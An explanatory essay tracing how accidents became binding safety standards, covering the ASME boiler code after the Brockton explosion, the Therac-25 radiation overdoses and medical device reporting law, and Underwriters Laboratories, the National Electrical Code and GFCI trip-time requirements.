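# How accidents have been turned into technical safety standards, and whether the same is happening with AI

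## What a safety standard is, and the steps from an accident to a binding rule

A technical safety standard is a written requirement for how people must build, test or manage a product or system so that it does not cause harm. Many standards began with an accident. People died, someone worked out why, engineers wrote down a way to prevent a repeat, and a legislature, regulator or insurer then made firms follow it. Standards for boilers, electrical goods, cars, trains and medical devices all developed in roughly this way, often slowly. Accidents now happen with artificial intelligence too, and comparing it with these older industries gives a rough measure of whether binding rules for it are forming fast enough.

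The computer scientist Nancy Leveson compared exploding steam boilers with computer software in an article in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She wrote that engineers analyse a failure and correct the design, and that the corrections eventually become part of standards, codes and regulations. She called this "a very slow way to accumulate knowledge".

### What a standard contains, and who writes it

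*An Ounce of Prevention* (Parkouda, 2019), a study for the Standards Council of Canada, defines a standard very loosely as anything that specifies how to do, test or identify something. Safety standards contain three kinds of requirement.

A design requirement specifies what a manufacturer must build into a product. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz gives the example of ISO 11540, the international standard that requires pen caps to have a hole in the top so that someone who swallows one is less likely to suffocate.

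A performance requirement sets a test result that a product must achieve and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. In the 1890s, for example, the American company Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance specified boiler steel that a workman could bend double and hammer, hot or cold, without cracking, as American Machinist reported in 1897.

A process requirement specifies the steps a firm must follow and document. ISO 45001, published in 2018, covers how an employer manages health and safety at work, but not how machines are designed.

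Design rules, such as a requirement that pen caps have a hole, are easy to inspect, but they hold everyone to the best idea available when the committee wrote them. Performance rules avoid this problem, provided there is a test that predicts safety. Where nobody has such a test or knows the right design, a committee may only be able to agree on a process rule. A firm can follow every step of a process rule and still ship a dangerous product.

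Engineering societies write many safety standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) says more than 800 volunteers work on its boiler code alone. National bodies such as the Standards Council of Canada oversee standards work within their countries, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, gives countries seats on its technical committees. Regulators also write standards, usually with industry representatives taking part. In Massachusetts, the board that makes boiler rules consists by law of a state inspector, an operating engineer, and one representative each of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers.

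### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A standard is voluntary when nobody has a legal duty to follow it. It becomes binding when an authority can penalise a firm, refuse it a licence or keep its product off the market for not meeting the standard. This can happen without any change to the standard's text.

A standard becomes binding most directly when a law cites it. In 1957 the Maine Legislature considered a bill requiring the state's boiler rules to "conform as nearly as practicable to the boiler code" of ASME and its amendments, so that a private committee's revisions would pass into the state's rules without a new statute. The Massachusetts General Court lets its board write rules or adopt those of a recognised engineering organisation. The European Union gives cited standards weaker legal force. A European standard becomes a "harmonised standard" once the Official Journal of the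 EU cites it, and a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the law, but the maker may try to prove compliance another way.

A regulator can also make a standard a condition of permission to operate. Massachusetts comes close to this with boilers. Chapter 146 of its laws provides for annual inspection, and the board that writes the construction rules also decides the form of the inspection certificate.

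Private parties can apply pressure without a statute. An insurer can refuse cover, and a large buyer can refuse stock. American insurers inspected boilers and later backed the testing of electrical products for the same reason. Parkouda recounts that in 2016 IKEA recalled 35.5 million dressers in Canada and the United States after several had tipped over and killed children, and promised that the dressers in its shops would meet a voluntary stability standard. Such demands bind only those who need the insurance or the sale.

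Lastly, a court may use a standard to measure reasonable care. If an injured person sues for negligence, the judge or jury has to decide what a careful firm would have done, and can refer to a published standard. In the nineteenth century, Britain and the United States both passed laws that compensated the families of passengers killed by negligent operators, but the laws contained no criteria for inspection, and Leveson reports in the IEEE PSES newsletter that the number of boiler explosions did not fall. A standard can also shield careless owners from liability. A French engineering manual of 1830 complained that complying with the state's boiler rules protected owners in law, although poor maintenance caused most accidents.

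### Six steps and three clocks

Between an accident and a working remedy, people have to do six things, roughly in this order:

1. Report the failure. This includes near misses, events that caused no harm but could readily have done so.
2. Find the cause.
3. Recommend a remedy.
4. Write the remedy down as a requirement precise enough for someone to check.
5. Make the requirement compulsory.
6. Install the remedy on equipment already in use, which engineers call a retrofit.

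The process can stall at any of these steps, so the time it takes can be measured in several ways. Accident-to-rule time runs from the accident credited with prompting a rule to the date the rule became law. Remedy-to-rule time runs from the first official recommendation of a remedy to the date it became compulsory. Rule-to-installation time runs from the date the rule became law to the date the remedy was in place on everything the rule covers.

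Accident-to-rule time and remedy-to-rule time can differ by decades for the same accident. The accident that gets the credit is often the last in a long series, so counting from it makes legislators look quicker than they were. If experts had been recommending the remedy for years beforehand, remedy-to-rule time will be much longer. Neither figure covers old equipment, which may stay in service long after the law has changed.

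### The American boiler code

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress responded in 1852 with a law on steamboat boilers, and steamboat accidents fell, but it passed no similar law for locomotives or factory boilers. By 1905, according to Leveson's figures, boiler explosions were killing 383 people a year in the United States and 14 in Britain. No state had a full legal code for boilers, though Massachusetts required a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and releases the steam if the water runs low.

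On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. (Some of ASME's histories give the date as 10 March, but the city's account and the trade press of the time agree on the 20th.) People would hear about an explosion this large without a reporting system. The Hartford company, which had insured and inspected the boiler, described the explosion in its journal the following month. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010) reproduces the article.

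Finding the cause took nine days. Evidence at an inquest on 29 March showed that the boiler's fusible plug, which melts when the water runs low, had not melted. That ruled out the usual explanation, a careless engineer who had let the water run low. Suspicion fell instead on the seam, where the maker had overlapped the edges of the shell's steel plates and riveted them together. A crack can grow inside such a "lap joint" without being visible on either plate. Hartford's inspector had passed the boiler as safe in December. Five experts, all boiler inspectors for the state or for insurers, testified that no known test could have found the crack. They had an interest in that conclusion, but the district attorney accepted it. He found nobody criminally responsible and laid the moral blame on "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

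The trade already knew all this. In November 1897 a boiler only four years old had exploded in Rochester, New York, killing one of Hartford's inspectors five minutes after he walked in. In a letter printed in American Machinist, the company's president blamed the same kind of hidden crack and said the company had already sent printed warnings to boiler makers across the country. But he explained the cracks differently. He thought they started when workmen hammered the cold plate edges into line, and the company advised makers to use more ductile steel and to bend the edges properly before rolling the plate. An inspector can hardly tell from a finished boiler whether the maker followed that advice. If the lap joint itself is at fault, the remedy is a different type of joint, and an inspector can see which type a boiler has.

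After a second boiler exploded at Lynn, Massachusetts, on 6 December 1906, butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under a riveted strap, were recommended for all boilers more than 40 inches across. The governor raised boiler safety in his address to the legislature the next month. This account comes from a post on a railway-preservation forum, *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (M Austin, 2012).

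Legislators then began on the earlier steps as well. In 1907 the Massachusetts House of Representatives considered a bill to make insurers report their boiler inspections to the chief of the District Police, and a *Resolve To Provide For Steam Boiler Investigations*. According to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015), the state's boiler Act dates from that year, and the first rules filled three pages. ASME's *Engineering History* says a five-man Board of Boiler Rules published its boiler laws in 1908. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* dates the board to 1906 and credits ASME with assembling it, which is hard to reconcile with the 1907 bills. It describes the laws as setting pressure limits, including 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, and guidelines for plugs and rivets.

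Accident-to-rule time in Massachusetts was two or three years. Remedy-to-rule time was even shorter if the recommendation after Lynn counts as the first official one. Hartford's warnings came at least ten years before the rule, but they don't count because an insurer's circular is not an official recommendation.

These rules applied in only one state. Manufacturers who sold boilers in several states had reason to want a single set of rules, and ASME's president, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company himself, proposed a national code in 1911. That September, ASME formed a committee under John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board. Other manufacturers opposed the code. Some objected to any limit on steam pressure, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer, accused ASME of underhand dealing and of trying to sabotage his firm. The 114-page code, known as the 1914 edition, came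 out in the spring of 1915 and required butt joints on larger boiler shells.

The code was still voluntary, and it became law one state at a time. New York introduced boiler rules in two stages, in July 1917 and January 1918. In December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the code uniformly, aiming for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". South Carolina had no boiler law until 18 May 2005, when one passed on the twentieth attempt, according to the National Board's *South Carolina's Boiler Law*. The time from the Grover explosion to a binding rule was therefore about two years, twelve years or a century, depending on the state.

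Installation is harder to date. The boiler that exploded at Brockton was fourteen years old, and the factory was using it only because its newer one was down for maintenance. A rule for new boilers already in force that morning would not have saved anyone. Construction rules generally apply only to new equipment. In Massachusetts today, a change that affects the construction of new boilers takes effect six months after filing and does not apply to boilers already in use. California's safety orders of 1925 defined a "non-Code" boiler, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations, so inspectors there evidently still dealt with such boilers ten years after the code appeared.

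### State rules in France, insurers in Britain

France did not wait for an accident of its own. In 1823, after news of explosions in Britain and the United States, the government asked the Academy of Sciences for rules. The Academy's commission proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and plates that melted at a set temperature, and state mining engineers inspected each boiler once a year. A circular of 1828 added what Fressoz believes to be the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object:

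t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness of the boiler wall in millimetres, d its diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler with a diameter of one metre and a working pressure of five atmospheres needed a wall 10.2 millimetres thick.

France could easily impose a safety standard on its steam engines because it had only about two hundred. Britain already had thousands when Parliament rejected a bill on steamboat boilers in 1817. Imposing a standard on all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have been unfair to anyone buying a new one. British manufacturers also argued that technology moved too fast for fixed rules and that owners already had reason to keep their boilers from bursting. Parliament regulated steamboat boilers in 1852 and factory boilers only in 1902.

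In between, private inspectors checked the boilers. Manchester industrialists founded an association in 1854, largely to keep the government out, and offered members regular inspections by an engineer. Few joined. An insurance company that the association's chief engineer helped to start in 1859 did far better, and insured more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. It charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and 3 for the insurance. British insurers made five visits a year, one of them to inspect the inside of the boiler, and looked for corrosion. The French engineers came once, inspected only the outside, and mostly checked that the required devices were present.

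In the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France, but the rate for insured British boilers was about 2. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of owner who bought insurance, and the British rates are inexact because nobody had a full count of boilers. Still, British explosions fell from the 1870s as inspection spread, decades before any binding rule for factories. For 1882–92 Fressoz gives annual rates of 4.9 explosions per 10,000 boilers in Britain, 4.8 in France and 20 in the United States, where boilers on land had no state standards and insurers had less reach. He attributes part of the American rate to poor machinery in remote sawmills.

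The French, meanwhile, had given up much of their system in 1865, when a decree issued under pressure from industrialists abolished the thickness rule and the annual state inspection. An 1880 decree made yearly inspection compulsory again, inside and out, but did not specify who was to do it.

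## Getting failures reported and explained: medical devices

A medical device failure can be harder to notice than a boiler explosion, because the person injured may already be ill and staff can easily attribute the injury to the illness or the treatment. Reporting the failure and finding its cause can then take years, compared with nine days after the Brockton boiler explosion. It took years with the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

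### Six overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. The Therac-25 produces a narrow beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration before it enters the patient. For deeper tissue, the beam strikes a target, which produces X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current. A turntable carries the equipment for both treatments. If the machine fires at X-ray strength with the wrong equipment in place, the patient gets a concentrated electron beam.

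A typical single dose was about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation then in use). A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. The six patients received their doses over small areas, and the figures are estimates.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
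| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Minor disability after skin grafts |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
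| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

The Kennestone patient told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. Later that month the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, phoned AECL and asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued, and AECL had formal notice of the lawsuit by November 1985. But AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it had first heard of the case in March 1986. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, nobody reported the injury to FDA until after the Tyler accidents.

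At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", and the same thing happened again, five times in all. Pressing P after a stop was normal practice. The machines stopped so often that a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most error messages were numbers that the operator's manual did not explain. The clinic suspected an overdose three days later, when the patient came back in pain, and AECL sent an engineer. On 1 August AECL wrote to American users and told them to check the turntable by eye before each treatment, but did not mention that a patient had been injured.

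### A repair for a guessed cause

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton failure. Its engineers suspected one of the three small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and found that a fault in one switch could produce an ambiguous signal. They changed the system so that the computer could still work out the position if one switch failed. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But the company wrote in its final report to FDA on the incident that it could not be firm about the cause and could "only suspect". Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably to blame.

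In September 1985 an independent consultant for the Hamilton clinic had already recommended a better remedy, which was to add a sensor (a potentiometer) that would measure the turntable's position separately from the computer. This check would guard against both a bad switch and a bad program, so he could recommend it without knowing what had caused the overdose. In November the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock, a device that blocks the beam when something is out of place. It also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction, so that the operator could no longer resume treatment by pressing P. AECL did not fit the interlock. Instead of making the machine shut down fully, it cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

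The switch repair also made the next accident harder to recognise. When a patient at Yakima developed red stripes on her hip in December 1985, the hospital staff considered the slotted trays that block part of the beam as a cause, but they had already thrown them away. They X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. The hospital wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986, and AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed improvement in safety.

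At Tyler in March 1986, the patient felt something like an electric shock and tried to get off the table. The operator was outside the shielded room, with the video monitor unplugged and the intercom broken, and she pressed P while he was getting up. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault, and suggested an electrical problem in the building. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says they also told him they knew of no other overdoses. An engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator was treating the second Tyler patient when the message "Malfunction 54" appeared again.

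This time Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually reproduced the message by editing the prescription quickly, though Hager had to practise before he could do it at will. AECL's engineer phoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error, and Hager told him that he needed to type the edits faster.

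### The two software faults

One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the program for an older machine, the Therac-6. It ran several tasks at once, which passed information to each other through shared variables. The fault at Tyler lay in the timing of these tasks:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that she had finished entering data.
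2. The program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. The program was supposed to look for edits while it waited for the magnets. But it looked only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off at the end of the first of several waiting periods. It missed any later edit.
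5. A separate task did pick up the edit and set the turntable for electrons. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and the program apparently contained no check that the two agreed.

The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready". The beam then overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. After the first shot in March, the display showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered, so the operator had good reason to press P again. A novice who typed slowly would not have triggered the fault.

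The second Yakima accident had a different cause. While the operator set up a treatment, the program ran a test routine several hundred times, each time adding 1 to a variable called Class3. If Class3 was not zero, the program checked the turntable's position before allowing the beam. Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went from 255 back to 0 and the program skipped the check.

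On 17 January 1987, the operator had set the turntable to a position for aligning the patient, in which a mirror and a lamp show where the beam will fall. He gave the command to return it to the treatment position just as Class3 reached zero. The beam came on at full energy with no target in place and nothing to spread it. AECL corrected this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

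### Why earlier machines did not kill anyone

The previous model, the Therac-20, contained the Tyler fault too. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that whenever new students started using his Therac-20, it blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week, then ran normally for months. After he heard about Tyler, he tried editing prescriptions in the odd ways students did and found the same error. It had only been a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The blown fuses were near misses that had been happening since the centre acquired the machine.

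AECL had decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software for many of the same checks. Its March 1983 safety analysis excluded any programming errors that testing had missed. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. FDA had allowed the machine onto the market under a procedure in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

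FDA first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. AECL filed its own report on 15 April 1986 and wrote to users the same day, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. On 2 May, FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a correction plan. AECL sent the first version in June and revised it five times. The Yakima overdose happened during these exchanges, the following January. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but the company had not yet installed them.

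In February 1987 the FDA had AECL tell clinics to stop routine use of the machine. An FDA official wrote in a memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. AECL's final plan, dated 21 July 1987, therefore included both the potentiometer and a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The consultant had recommended the potentiometer in September 1985, and four more patients received overdoses before AECL announced in February 1987 that it would fit one.

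### Who has to report, and what

The Georgia hospital had no duty to tell FDA about its patient's injury. According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*, mandatory reporting began on 13 December 1984, six months before the overdose, but only for manufacturers and importers.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal programmes for Congress, surveyed hospitals about problems with ten types of device during 1984. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) reported that 99 percent of the problems never reached FDA. Hospitals told someone outside about roughly half of them, usually the manufacturer or distributor and usually by word of mouth. When the problem had injured a patient, they told an outsider less than half the time. Most hospitals took steps to prevent the problem from recurring on their own premises, which protected their own patients but did not alert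 other hospitals or FDA.

The survey covered the year before the manufacturers' duty took effect, so the 99 percent figure does not measure how well that duty worked. GAO expected the duty to help only slightly, because a manufacturer cannot pass on a problem it never hears about. Reports to FDA did rise, from about 2,500 a year before the rule to about 18,000 a year afterwards, according to *Medical Devices*, Bowsher's (1989) testimony to Congress as head of GAO. But only a quarter of the manufacturers that FDA expected to report did so in any given year. When FDA first inspected a group of manufacturers for compliance, a third did not know they had to report. The group was not a random sample, so the share among all manufacturers may have been higher or lower.

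Congress extended the duty to hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities in the Safe Medical Devices Act, which became law on 28 November 1990. A facility has ten working days to report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" a device probably contributed to a death or serious injury. It must report a death to both FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer alone, unless it does not know who the manufacturer is. FDA also receives a summary of all these reports twice a year. To make hospitals less afraid of reporting, Congress barred the use of the reports in private lawsuits unless the person reporting knew the information was false.

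This law might not have stopped the Therac-25 much sooner. Under it, the Kennestone hospital would have reported the burn to AECL, which had already dismissed the physicist's question, and FDA would have learned of it from the next half-yearly summary. FDA could still have known several months before the accidents at Tyler. The staff at Yakima had considered the right explanation and rejected it, so they might not have reported anything.

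The dates don't fit very well with the claim, sometimes made, that the Therac-25 accidents led to the Act. A senator requested GAO's survey on 26 February 1986, before either Tyler accident, and the survey concerned problems from 1984. The overdoses may still have added to the pressure on Congress. Leveson and Turner mention the 1990 change in the law but don't attribute it to the accidents.

The Act gave FDA until November 1991 to write the detailed rules, but FDA did not publish the final regulation for hospitals and manufacturers until December 1995, to take effect the following July. In the meantime, the statute required hospitals to report, but they had only non-binding guidance on how to comply. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers had told FDA of about 5,000 deaths between fiscal years 1992 and 1995 that hospitals had not reported, though the law may not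 have required a report in every case.

The threshold for a report is harder to set. If the law covers only deaths and serious injuries, events like the blown fuses in Chicago go unreported. American manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. But a low threshold gives early warning only if there are enough people to read the reports. When the number of reports rose in the 1990s, FDA dealt with deaths and injuries first and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years.

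A voluntary system avoids some of this burden, but people have to know about it and make the effort to use it. Slightly more than half of the health professionals in GAO's survey had not heard of FDA's voluntary programme. GAO suggested recruiting a representative sample of hospitals to report problems to manufacturers. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, replied that hospitals had been reluctant to join a similar effort in 1980. A sample would be a good way to measure how common a known problem is, but it could easily have missed every Therac-25 in the United States, because there were only five.

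Missing reports are hard to count, but comparing two sets of records can reveal them. The 5,000 deaths came to light because GAO compared manufacturers' reports with those of hospitals. GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* shows that almost half of the recalls in the most serious class had no associated problem report. Inspectors can also read a company's complaint files. GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor* reports that the maker of a home monitor for interrupted breathing received at least 70 complaints linking the device to deaths between 1983 and 1989, and did not fully comply with the reporting rule. FDA inspected the company eight times from 1984 to 1989 but did not identify the under-reporting until four years after the rule took effect.

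Medical devices that contain AI come under the same reporting rules as other devices. Reports go into the same database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE), which FDA set up in 1992. Failures of AI devices may be harder to see than those of the Therac-25. If a program overlooks a tumour on a scan, the patient has no burn to reveal the error, and the doctor who accepted the result may see the mistake as their own. GAO found in 1986 that hospitals were less likely to report problems outside the hospital when they blamed the user than when they blamed the manufacturer. A small number of reports about an AI device is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Developers of AI outside medicine have separate reporting duties, if any.

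### A standard for writing software

Investigators can correct a software fault once they understand it, but the next program will have different faults. Leveson and Turner listed the basic engineering practices that AECL had apparently neglected: documentation, quality assurance, simple design, records to help trace errors, and testing of each part of the program as well as the whole machine. They also insisted that safety should never depend on software alone.

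The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical equipment, later turned practices of this kind into written requirements. IEC 60601-1-4 required manufacturers of medical electrical systems containing programmable electronics to manage risk throughout development. IEC 62304 covers medical software more generally. Under it, manufacturers must plan the work, write down what the software has to do, test it, control changes to it, investigate problems after release, and keep records that someone else can check.

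How much of this work a manufacturer has to do depends on the harm a failure could cause. Software belongs in Class A if its failure cannot injure anyone, Class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. Class C has the most requirements, including a detailed design for each unit of the program. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so it cannot rely on a low estimated probability of failure like AECL's 10⁻¹¹. A safeguard outside the software, such as a hardware interlock, can justify a lower class, so a manufacturer that removes one may have to do more work on its software.

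IEC 62304 is a process standard because nobody knows a test that would show medical software to be safe. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Neither would have given much assurance of safety, because one fault appeared only when the operator made an edit within eight seconds, and the other only when a command came on one pass in 256. A committee also could not prescribe a single correct design for programs as different as those in an infusion pump and a scanner.

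Records required by a process rule can also be wrong. In 1987 AECL sent the FDA test data meant to show that it had fixed the editing fault. An FDA reviewer pointed out that the data showed the opposite. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

IEC 62304 closely fits the problems behind the Therac-25 accidents, but that resemblance is most of the evidence that the accidents led to the standard. In 1993, Leveson and Turner connected the accidents with changes at the FDA, which had since begun to improve its reporting system and extend its guidelines to software. They also said the accidents had intensified work by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which had set up a group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979. Neither connection directly involves an IEC committee. In the United States, the FDA accepts IEC 62304 as evidence of sound development but does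 not require it.

Their advice about hardware has been followed less. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Electrode leads: a fault with a simple remedy

Some accidents need far less investigation. Electrode leads connect a patient's body to equipment such as a breathing monitor. Unprotected leads have exposed metal at the end that plugs into the equipment, and patients died when somebody plugged that end into mains power instead of the monitor. The cause was obvious, and so was the remedy of using a connector whose metal parts cannot touch a live contact.

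FDA (1995) proposed in June of that year to set a standard for the leads and ban unprotected ones, having concluded that warning labels could not adequately deal with the risk. A shielded connector protects the patient even if the nurse or parent holding the lead has not read the label or has forgotten it. FDA published the final rule, *Medical Devices; Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires* (1997), on 9 May 1997.

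FDA's rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, cites an existing test in one subclause of IEC 601-1, an international standard for medical electrical equipment. An inspector can apply the test to a lead without knowing anything about how the manufacturer works. The first deadline, for leads used with breathing monitors and other listed devices, was 11 May 1998, a year after FDA issued the rule.

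## Writing a requirement that can be tested: electrical products and wiring

The FDA could regulate electrode leads by citing one subclause of an existing standard because someone had already written a test for them. When electric lighting went on sale around 1880, there were no such tests and no wiring rules. Installers improvised, and by 1881 one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. Fire insurers paid for the damage, so they wanted to know which equipment was dangerous before it caused a fire.

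### A laboratory paid for by insurers

The World's Columbian Exposition, which opened in Chicago in May 1893, had miles of electrical wiring in buildings faced with plaster and jute. The year before, the fire insurers had considered refusing to cover it. Two of their associations brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. Merrill had already asked his employer to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but it had refused. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers agreed to cover the fair at least partly because of his inspections.

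In 1894, Merrill opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with backing from insurers and some electrical manufacturers. It had $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, was on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill found it was fireproof but no good as an insulator.

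The asbestos report also shows that a product can pass a sound test and still kill people. According to UL's own history, the work of UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Fire insurers were paying to find out whether asbestos resisted fire, and it did, but nobody was testing what happened to people who breathed the dust.

UL began putting labels on approved products in 1906, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches matched the sample. In 1917 it separated its finances from the insurers and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. About half the products submitted at that time passed. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, which removed the most obvious incentive to approve a bad product, though UL still had some reason to keep its customers happy.

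A UL label has no legal force of its own. UL only "lists" products, and government inspectors approve them, according to *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage for Protection Against Hazardous Shock*, a 1976 National Bureau of Standards study. The study adds that in practice, inspectors often treat a listing as approval.

### One code for wiring

A safe lamp can still start a fire if someone wires it badly. By 1895 the United States had five conflicting codes for electrical installations. In March 1896 insurers, electrical manufacturers, power companies, architects and telegraph companies met in New York to agree on a single code. They met in a hall belonging to ASME, the engineering society that later wrote the boiler code. Merrill attended for the National Board of Fire Underwriters.

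A history in the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules describes an earlier joint bureau, which insurers and electric companies founded in 1890. The bureau produced a code, but its president never called a second meeting, and the insurers went on changing the rules without the electric companies. C. H. Wilmerding, who spoke for the power companies, complained that they often had to throw out stock because the rules had changed. But he accepted that "we cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years", and he proposed a permanent committee to make the changes.

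The delegates drew on the five American codes and on German and English rules, as Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* recounts. They sent a draft to more than 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, according to PASS National, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the result in place of its own rules. It came out in 1897 as the National Electrical Code.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) now publishes the code and revises it every three years. A new edition becomes law only when a state, county or city adopts it, and some adopt it with changes. For example, the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 Adoption Review Committee Change Summary* (2025) lists the concerns a committee recorded as it reviewed each change in the 2026 edition. Local inspectors enforce the adopted edition, which generally covers only new buildings and major renovations.

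### From an injury to a number

One of the code's best-known requirements is for a device called a ground-fault circuit interrupter, or GFCI. Suppose a bare wire inside an appliance touches its metal case, and someone touches the case with one hand and a water tap with the other. Current then flows through the person to the ground. The lowest resistance of a human body between the hands is about 500 ohms, so an American 120-volt supply could drive up to 120 ÷ 500 = 0.24 amperes, or 240 milliamperes (mA), through it. A household fuse or circuit breaker would not protect the person, because it is designed to protect the wiring and does not act until the current exceeds 15 or 20 amperes, more than 60 times as much.

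Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, reported 25 years of experiments on how much current a person can take and still let go of a live conductor. Above a certain level, the current contracts the hand muscles and the person cannot open the hand. Dalziel put the highest reasonably safe current at 9 mA for men and 6 mA for women, and could not get reliable figures for children. Slightly larger currents can also contract the chest muscles and stop breathing, which can kill within minutes. Larger ones can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood and rarely recovers by itself. Researchers could not induce fibrillation in people, so they estimated its threshold from experiments on animals.

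A GFCI compares the current going out to an appliance with the current coming back. If some is missing, it must be leaking to the ground, possibly through a person, so the device cuts the power. American engineers developed a version in 1962 that tripped at 5 mA, just below Dalziel's limit for women.

The person still gets a shock, because a GFCI cannot reduce the current and can only cut it off quickly. UL's standard for the devices, UL 943, therefore sets a maximum time. Schneider Electric, which makes them, gives the formula for fault currents from 6 to 264 mA:

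T = (20/I)^1.43

T is the longest time, in seconds, that the device may take to trip, and I is the fault current in milliamperes. For a small fault of 6 mA, T = (20/6)^1.43 = 5.59 seconds. For the 240 mA fault described above, T = (20/240)^1.43 = 0.029 seconds.

The large difference makes sense given how each current affects the body. At 6 mA most adults can still let go, and someone who cannot is in danger only if the current continues much longer. At 240 mA the heart may begin to fibrillate almost at once. UL analyzed the animal and human data and concluded that any combination of current and time below the curve should be safe even for a two-year-old.

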